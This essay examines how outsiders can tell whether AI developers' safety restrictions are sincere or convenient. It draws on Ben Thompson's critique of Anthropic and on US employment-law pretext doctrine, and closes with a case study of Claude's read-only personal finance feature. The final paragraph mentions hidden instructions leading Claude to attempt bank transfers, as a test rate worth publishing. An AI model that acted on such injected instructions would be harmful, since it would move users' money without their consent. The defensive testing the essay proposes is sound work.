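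Another error is to collect only restrictions that developers later reversed. Suppose that developers announce 100 restrictions, 80 for sincere safety reasons and 20 as a cover for something else. They later lift 20 of the sincere ones and 16 of the others. Someone who studies only the 36 lifted restrictions will find that 44% were a cover, although the true share is 20%. Lifted restrictions get most of the attention because reversals are news. Meta's decision to withhold its speech model Voicebox is much less well known than OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2, which it later released. Restrictions that developers never announced are missing from both the lifted and the unlifted groups, and nobody outside the companies can say how many there are.

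A harmless outcome is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that releasing a model carries a 10% risk of serious harm, and a 50% chance that it carries none. The developer releases it and nothing bad happens. Even if the release was risky, there was a 90% chance of no serious harm, so the probability that it was risky falls only from 50% to about 47%. If the developer restricted the model first, a harmless outcome is even harder to interpret, because the restriction may have prevented the harm.

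People who decide that a developer is sincere may assume that it is also right. A developer can honestly believe that its model is dangerous after running a poor test. A sincere developer is less likely to be hiding contrary evidence, but sincerity does not improve the evidence it has.

### Ben Thompson on sincere and convenient reasons

Ben Thompson, who writes about the technology business, relies on this difference in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (Stratechery, June 2026). He accepts that Anthropic believes its safety reasons and that its cautious release of Mythos was justified, but he thinks those reasons keep leading the company to decisions that are good for business.

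Thompson starts from the weak position of companies that sell access to models. Competitors can copy a model's abilities cheaply, so the price falls, and the lasting profit goes to whoever owns the product people use. AI developers therefore want to replace software companies rather than supply them. They also need records of real work to improve their models, and they get these records when people work directly in their products.

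Thompson then notes that when Anthropic released Fable 5, it began keeping data on all use of the model for 30 days, even for business customers it had promised not to keep data on. Anthropic said it needed the data to prevent jailbreaks and would not train on it. Thompson points out that the company did nothing to guarantee this for the future, such as storing the data with a third party. He also discusses the hidden limit on helping people build competing models, which Anthropic quickly reversed. He does not blame Anthropic for refusing to help rivals, but he thinks the policy showed that it believes nobody else should build such models.

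Thompson thinks these justifications work because, to Anthropic, "they aren't justifications". He compares Anthropic to Apple, which he says has always presented self-serving decisions as good for its users, and was often right. He worries that people so sure of their own good intentions may excuse almost anything they do, and that a company building superintelligence could do far more damage than a phone maker.

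One could answer that motive doesn't matter if a restriction is sound. A pharmacist who refuses to sell a dangerous drug for fear of a lawsuit protects the customer just as well as one who refuses out of kindness. If Mythos Preview could break into widely used software and Anthropic had no adequate safeguard, restricting it was reasonable even if the company also enjoyed the publicity. An outsider who can check the danger and the restriction directly doesn't need to know Anthropic's motives.

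A developer's motive matters more when outsiders can't check its claims. They then have to rely on the developer's judgment, and people tend to examine convenient conclusions less strictly than inconvenient ones. Knowing the motive also helps predict what the developer will do if safety stops being profitable.

A useful test is whether the developer had an equally safe option that would have benefited it less. Anthropic probably had one for the 30-day records. An outside company could have held the data and released it only for security investigations, which would have helped Anthropic catch jailbreaks without leaving it free to train on the data later. There could be good objections to this, since investigations might be slower and hackers would have another company to attack. Still, the safety reason for keeping the records doesn't by itself explain why Anthropic had to hold them.

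Anthropic does better on the test in other cases. Its refusal to drop two safeguards for the Department of War put its government contracts at risk, and it still turns away customers who would pay for Mythos. Both cases count against Thompson's remark, made with some irony, that every policy change "happens to be great for business". Thompson suggests that a reputation for principle attracts researchers, which may offset some of the harm to the business. But if every loss counts as an investment in reputation, no evidence could disprove the theory that Anthropic's policies serve its business.

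Thompson also made predictions that outsiders can check. He expects Anthropic to restrict developers' direct access to its models while offering more of the models' abilities through its own products, and to give safety as the reason. He also suspects Anthropic will eventually train on the records if customers accept the new data policy.

### How American employment law handles mixed motives

American courts have long dealt with organisations that give an acceptable reason for a decision but may have had another. An employer can legally dismiss someone for poor work but not because of their race. Courts call a false reason that covers up the real one a pretext.

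The usual method comes from the Supreme Court's 1973 decision in *McDonnell Douglas v. Green*. The company had refused to rehire Percy Green, a Black mechanic and civil rights activist, citing his part in protests that blocked roads to its plant. Under the Court's method, the employee first presents enough evidence to make discrimination plausible. The employer must then state a lawful reason, and the employee can try to show that it is a pretext. The Court said it would be especially relevant if the company had kept or rehired white workers who had done something equally serious.

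Those workers are comparators, and AI products can be comparators too. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are good comparators because they share a model and a price. OpenAI's preset and cloned voices are another good pair because the same technology produces both. ElevenLabs is a weaker comparator for OpenAI because it had less to lose.

Courts also look for shifting explanations. An employer invites suspicion if it blames lateness in the dismissal letter and budget cuts in court, but usually not if it only adds detail. OpenAI's reasons for delaying erotica in ChatGPT also changed, but they don't contradict one another, and the company may have learned more over time.

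Timing can suggest a motive, but courts treat it cautiously. In *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001), a case about alleged retaliation, the Supreme Court said that an employee who relies on timing alone must show that the events were "very close" in time. It added that when an employer goes ahead with something it was already considering, that is no evidence of retaliation. By that standard, Anthropic's decision to relax a security rule eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 looks suspicious. OpenAI's 2025 revision of its safety framework looks less so, because the company had said in 2023 that its definitions were speculative and would change.

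Showing that a stated reason is false does not prove what the real reason was. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), the Supreme Court held that a court does not have to find discrimination just because it disbelieves the employer's explanation. The employer may have lied to hide something embarrassing but legal. A developer that invents a safety reason might likewise be hiding a shortage of computers, a quarrel with a supplier or a product that doesn't work.

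*Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989) is the closest model for cases in which a decision had two real reasons. Price Waterhouse, an accounting firm, had declined to make Ann Hopkins a partner. Some partners had made sexist remarks about her, while others had complained about how she treated staff. The Court allowed the firm to avoid liability if it could prove that it would have made the same decision without the sexism. In 1991, Congress changed this rule so that an employee can win by showing that discrimination was a motivating factor, although an employer can still limit what the employee recovers by proving that it would have made the same decision anyway.

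The same-decision question separates the three hypotheses about Mythos Preview. It also shows why asking only "Would Anthropic have released the model if it had been harmless?" can mislead. If the danger and the computer shortage were each enough to stop the release, the answer is no, because the shortage would still have stopped it, and someone might wrongly conclude that safety played no part. The outsider also has to ask whether Anthropic would have released the dangerous model with plenty of computers.

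Employment law is a limited guide to judging an AI developer's stated reasons, because it forbids particular motives, and wanting to save money or beat a competitor is not among them. An employee who sues can also demand internal documents and question managers under oath, which an outsider usually cannot do. A court has to pick a winner, usually by deciding which side is more likely to be right, while an outsider can be 55% confident in an explanation and wait for more evidence.

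The most important difference is how much sincerity matters. In discrimination cases, many federal appeals courts ask whether the employer honestly believed its reason, even if it was mistaken. That test makes sense there, but the public needs to know whether a model is dangerous, and a developer's honest mistake can leave people exposed to harm or deprive them of a useful product.

### A live case: Claude can read bank accounts but not move money

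On November 5, 2026, Anthropic began offering a personal finance feature in Claude to paying individual subscribers in the United States. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Opens Claude Personal Finance Beta to U.S. Subscribers* (2026) reported that a user can connect up to 16 banks. Claude can then read balances, credit limits and up to 24 months of transactions. It cannot move or manage money, or see investment holdings, trades, interest rates or account terms.

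Users sign in to their bank through Plaid, a company that connects apps to banks, so Claude never receives the password. *Anthropic's Claude Can Now Read Your Bank Accounts* (Ehsan, 2026) explains that Claude can find duplicate charges and rising bills in the bank data but cannot review someone's retirement account or judge their mortgage rate.

Neither article gives a reason from Anthropic for the ban on moving money. In *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking*, Keverenge (2026) called it "a more cautious approach", but those are the reporter's words. A record of the restriction should leave Anthropic's reason blank. Otherwise, readers may later remember caution as the company's own explanation, as happened with Claude's missing web search.

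Claude can already help move money elsewhere. *Mercury*, a page in Anthropic's directory of services that connect to Claude, describes a tool from the financial company Mercury that lets Claude set up payments and transfers for a user to approve. Found's similar tool is read-only, and Found tells customers to send payments in its own app. Since Claude can use both tools, the difference must come from what each company decided to build or allow. With Mercury's tool, Anthropic also doesn't handle the approval step and probably avoids much of the blame for a bad transfer.

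Anthropic's own products also differ. Two weeks before the finance feature, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) announced a waiting list for an agent that works on its own initiative. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s New AI Agent Purchases Business Supplies* (2026) reported that its tasks include buying business supplies, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s Claude Duet Requires Approval for Sensitive Actions* (2026) reported that it needs the user's approval for certain actions. So Anthropic doesn't object to Claude spending money in general. OpenAI draws a similar line with its dots, which can shop with approval but leave bank transfers to the user. This distinction fits a worry about mistakes that are hard to reverse.

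Other details suggest an unfinished product. Interest rates are missing, and fear of bad transfers can't explain that, because reading a rate doesn't move any money. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Claude Personal Finance Ahead of Nasdaq Listing* (2026) noted that ChatGPT's version, launched nearly six months earlier, has more investment and credit features. OpenAI uses credit reports from Experian, for example. Anthropic may not have built as much yet, or it may be avoiding anything that resembles investment advice.

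We can adapt the hypotheses from the Mythos example to this case. The capability limit here is that Anthropic may not have finished building a way to send payments from the feature. If Claude is unreliable, that counts as a safety reason, because a wrong transfer harms the user. The predictions below date from early December 2026, before anyone knows the answer.

| Hypothesis | What outsiders should see if it is true | Would a finished payment system be enough to end the ban? | Would safe transfers be enough? |
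|---|---|---|---|
| A: the limit alone | Transfers arrive soon after Anthropic builds the system or finds a partner, with no new evidence about errors or attacks | Yes | No |
| B: safety alone | Anthropic first publishes better test results or adds a check that Claude cannot skip, and may start with small transfers between a user's own accounts | No | Yes |
| C: either | A finished payment system changes nothing until the safety evidence also improves | No | No |

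Legal restrictions could also explain the ban. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic is looking into partnerships with regulated financial companies and licensed professionals, but has not said when they might begin. If transfers became available after such a partnership, the obstacle could have been either legal or an unfinished payment system, so outsiders would need to know what the partner contributed. Banks may object too. Keverenge noted that Bank of America had recently warned customers not to give AI assistants their passwords.

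Commercial pressure makes the case harder to interpret. PYMNTS found that Claude's share of consumers who use AI to manage money had risen only from 3% to 4%, while ChatGPT's share was 15%. Anthropic therefore has a reason to add features quickly. But it also filed an amended prospectus on November 2 for a planned Nasdaq listing, according to Ehsan, and a company about to sell shares would not want its chatbot to empty a customer's account. If the ban ends shortly after the listing, readers won't be able to tell from the timing alone whether Anthropic was waiting for the sale or for better safeguards.

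Anthropic could settle much of this now by publicly answering the table's last two questions. It could say whether a working payment system already exists, whether any law prevents Claude from making transfers, and how often Claude chooses the wrong amount or recipient in tests. It could also publish how often hidden instructions cause Claude to attempt a transfer, and how low both rates must be before it lifts the ban. If it chose a limit of one wrong transfer in 10,000, about 30,000 test transfers without a mistake would give 95% confidence that Claude met the limit.
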